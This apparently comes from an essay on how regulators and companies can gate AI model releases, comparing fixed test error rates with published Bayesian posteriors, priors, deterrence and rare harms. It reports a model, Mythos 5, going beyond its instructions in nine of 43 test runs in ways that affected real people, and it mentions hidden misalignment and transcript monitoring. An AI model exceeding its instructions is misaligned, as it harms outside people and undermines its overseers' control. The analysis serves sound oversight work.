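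When applicants are unsure whether their systems are safe, the regulator can still learn something from their willingness to pay for a test. But if tests are cheap and releases lucrative, the regulator learns very little. Suppose it uses a 0.1% test for the $1 billion release, one-fifth of the size that would just deter bad applications. To pass, a system must complete 688 tasks without a failure, which a system with a 0.1% failure rate does half the time. A developer breaks even on applying if it thinks its system has only a 0.8% chance of being that safe. If every developer were this doubtful, about 20% of the approved systems would be unsafe.

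The minimax argument also relies on a large supply of bad products. But only a few companies can train a leading AI model, and they have usually spent far more on training than they will spend on tests. The regulator can study each company and check whether its earlier predictions were right. This favors using posteriors for the most advanced models. Fixed error rates suit the many smaller products that companies build on these models better, because such products are cheap to produce and their makers may have no track record.

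A company's record is less useful when its models change quickly. Anthropic's report cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. That evidence is reasonable if the new models resemble the old, but the report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

### Whose prior?

A regulator who relies on posteriors has to choose a prior, and informed people disagree widely about the risks of AI. Suppose a system is either unsafe, failing on 1% of tasks, or safe, failing on 0.1%. One assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe, while another puts the chance at 0.1%. After 528 tasks without a failure, these probabilities fall to about 0.2% and 0.0008%. The assessors still disagree, but both would now approve the system under a rule that allowed at most a 1% chance of its being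 unsafe.

The second assessor would have approved it without any test. If developers could choose the prior, they would choose that assessor's, and an unsafe system would always pass.

The regulator could instead impose the 20% prior, which would require 355 tasks without a failure. An unsafe system passes that test 2.8% of the time, and that chance is worth $28 million to its developer. If developers responded by submitting more unsafe systems, the 20% prior would become too optimistic.

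Amodei similarly argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers build the models and how governments oversee them, and is therefore not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, a prior based on today's models applies only to developers who face today's gates.

### Resisting pressure

Once a company has trained a model worth billions, it has a strong reason to argue that a poor test result doesn't matter. A published rule makes that argument harder to accept. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Regulators can come under similar pressure if they worry that another country's companies will get ahead.

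A rule offers little protection if its author can change it at will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Flexibility is valuable because a test of AI systems can become obsolete within months. Even with 38 of its hardest tasks, METR could not set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. A regulator bound to those tasks for five years would soon approve almost anything. The regulator could instead commit to a procedure for replacing tests, and announce each new test and its error rate before developers apply.

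A regulator can commit to either error rates or posteriors, so the need to resist pressure doesn't by itself favor error rates. But an error rate is easier for outsiders to check, because they can see how many tasks the system attempted and how many it failed. A posterior that combines interviews, confidential documents and expert opinion leaves more room for someone to adjust the answer.

### Harms too rare to test for

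Some harms are too rare for any test to exclude, which is the strongest reason to look beyond error rates. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. To show at the 5% level that a new model's rate was lower, a regulator would need about 141,000 tasks without an incident. At the 0.5% level, it would need about 249,000.

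Automated searches can cover more transcripts. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But the first scan had left out relevant transcripts, so the reliability of a clean result depends on which transcripts were searched. Searching past transcripts also does not help with a harm that must not happen even once.

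A posterior can't replace the missing evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will cause a disaster on one task in a million, and otherwise it never will. After 528 tasks without a disaster, that chance falls only to 0.9995%. Someone who started with an estimate of 20% would still be at about 20%.

A published posterior would at least make it obvious that the test had contributed almost nothing, and would show how much other evidence had contributed, such as a finding that the model lacks the skills to cause the disaster. A certificate of passing at the 0.5% level could easily give readers the impression that the test had contributed a lot.

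### Harms of unequal size

A single failure rate gives a trivial error the same weight as help with a weapon. In deVadoss's model, every failure does one unit of harm. A regulator can account for differences in severity by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm and requiring the system to meet them all. A system that is unsafe in any one respect must then pass the test for that harm, so its chance of approval stays below 0.5% without any correction for multiple tests.

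Requiring a system to pass several tests also rejects more safe systems. If a safe system has a 59% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only about a 21% chance of passing all three. Longer tests that allow a few failures reject fewer safe systems, but a regulator may not want to allow any failures when testing for the worst harms.

The conditions of the test also affect how serious a failure is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests of Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organizations. It had internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. The result suggests a failure rate between 10% and 36% under those conditions. It doesn't show how often customers would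 see such behavior with the safeguards on, or how much harm it would do.

Weighing those possibilities requires probabilities and a judgment about how bad each outcome would be. A Bayesian analysis uses both, whereas the deterrence condition depends only on the developer's costs and profits. It gives the same 0.5% error rate for a chatbot that might insult people as for one that might help them make a virus, if each costs $5 million to test and would earn $1 billion.

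### Combining a fixed rule with a published posterior

A regulator can use a fixed error rate for harms that tests can measure and a posterior for the rest. For each measurable harm, it would announce a limit, a test and a false approval rate low enough to deter bad applications. Assessors would then publish their posterior probability that the system is dangerous in ways the tests don't cover, along with their prior and the evidence they used to update it.

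Combining a fixed error rate with a reported posterior deters bad applications only if a favorable posterior can't get a failed system approved. Suppose 0.5% of unsafe systems pass the test, and the regulator approves one in twenty of those that fail because the assessors are optimistic. An unsafe system's chance of approval then rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%, and its application is worth $55 million on average instead of $5 million.

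Letting an unfavorable posterior block a system that passed the test does not weaken deterrence, because it can only lower an unsafe system's chance of approval. But it makes approval less predictable for developers with safe systems. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Publishing the prior would help, since a developer could see which assumption led to the refusal and challenge it.

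Publication also lets outsiders check the assessors over time. If the assessors give each of 50 releases a 2% chance of a serious incident within six months, about one release should have one. If ten do, the assessors were too optimistic. Catastrophes are too rare for this check, so outsiders would have to judge the assessors on lesser incidents.

A fixed error rate is harder to apply when a developer releases new versions often. Halving the permitted error rate with each version soon leaves good versions with almost no chance of approval. deVadoss also considers alpha-investing, in which a developer has an allowance of permitted error, uses some of it on each test and gains more with each approval. In a simulation of 24 versions, alpha-investing approved 92% of the acceptable versions, while halving approved 21%. Alpha-investing limits the share of approvals that are bad, but it still approved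 at least one bad version in 34% of runs.

This method can weaken deterrence, because the allowance grows with each success. With the simulation's settings, a developer that had won ten approvals in a row could have its next version tested at the 33% level or looser. If that version were unsafe and worth $1 billion, applying would bring in at least $330 million on average. The regulator would need to cap the size of every test at the level that deters such applications, however large the allowance.

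### When a company runs its own gate

A company that decides whether to release its own model is both regulator and applicant. It can't deter itself from applying, so the deterrence condition gives it no reason to choose 0.5% over any other error rate. A posterior, combined with an estimate of how good or bad each outcome would be, is a better guide for the company than a fixed error rate.

The company's estimate of those costs may leave out most of the harm. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to the company and $3 billion to its customers, with a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, which exceeds the $4 billion total benefit, so society would be better off without the release. If the company can lose at most $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million, and the release looks profitable. The company would then make the wrong decision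 for everyone else even if it calculated the posterior correctly.

An internal gate can still work somewhat like an external one if different people run the tests and sell the product. The product team then resembles an applicant, and the company's leaders can commit to a rule that the team can't change. The team must also not be able to retry without penalty. If it submits ten versions of an unsafe model to a 5% test, it has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. deVadoss proposes that the regulator set an error limit for the whole company and let the company divide it among its products, which would prevent this.

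Outsiders can rely on an internal threshold only if the company doesn't move it or interpret it generously. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons in its August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

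Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei wants the law to require this of all leading developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Better access makes an evaluator's posterior more accurate, but it doesn't stop a release if the company can ignore the result. Amodei also argues that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, because a single company that didn't go along with the others could endanger the public.
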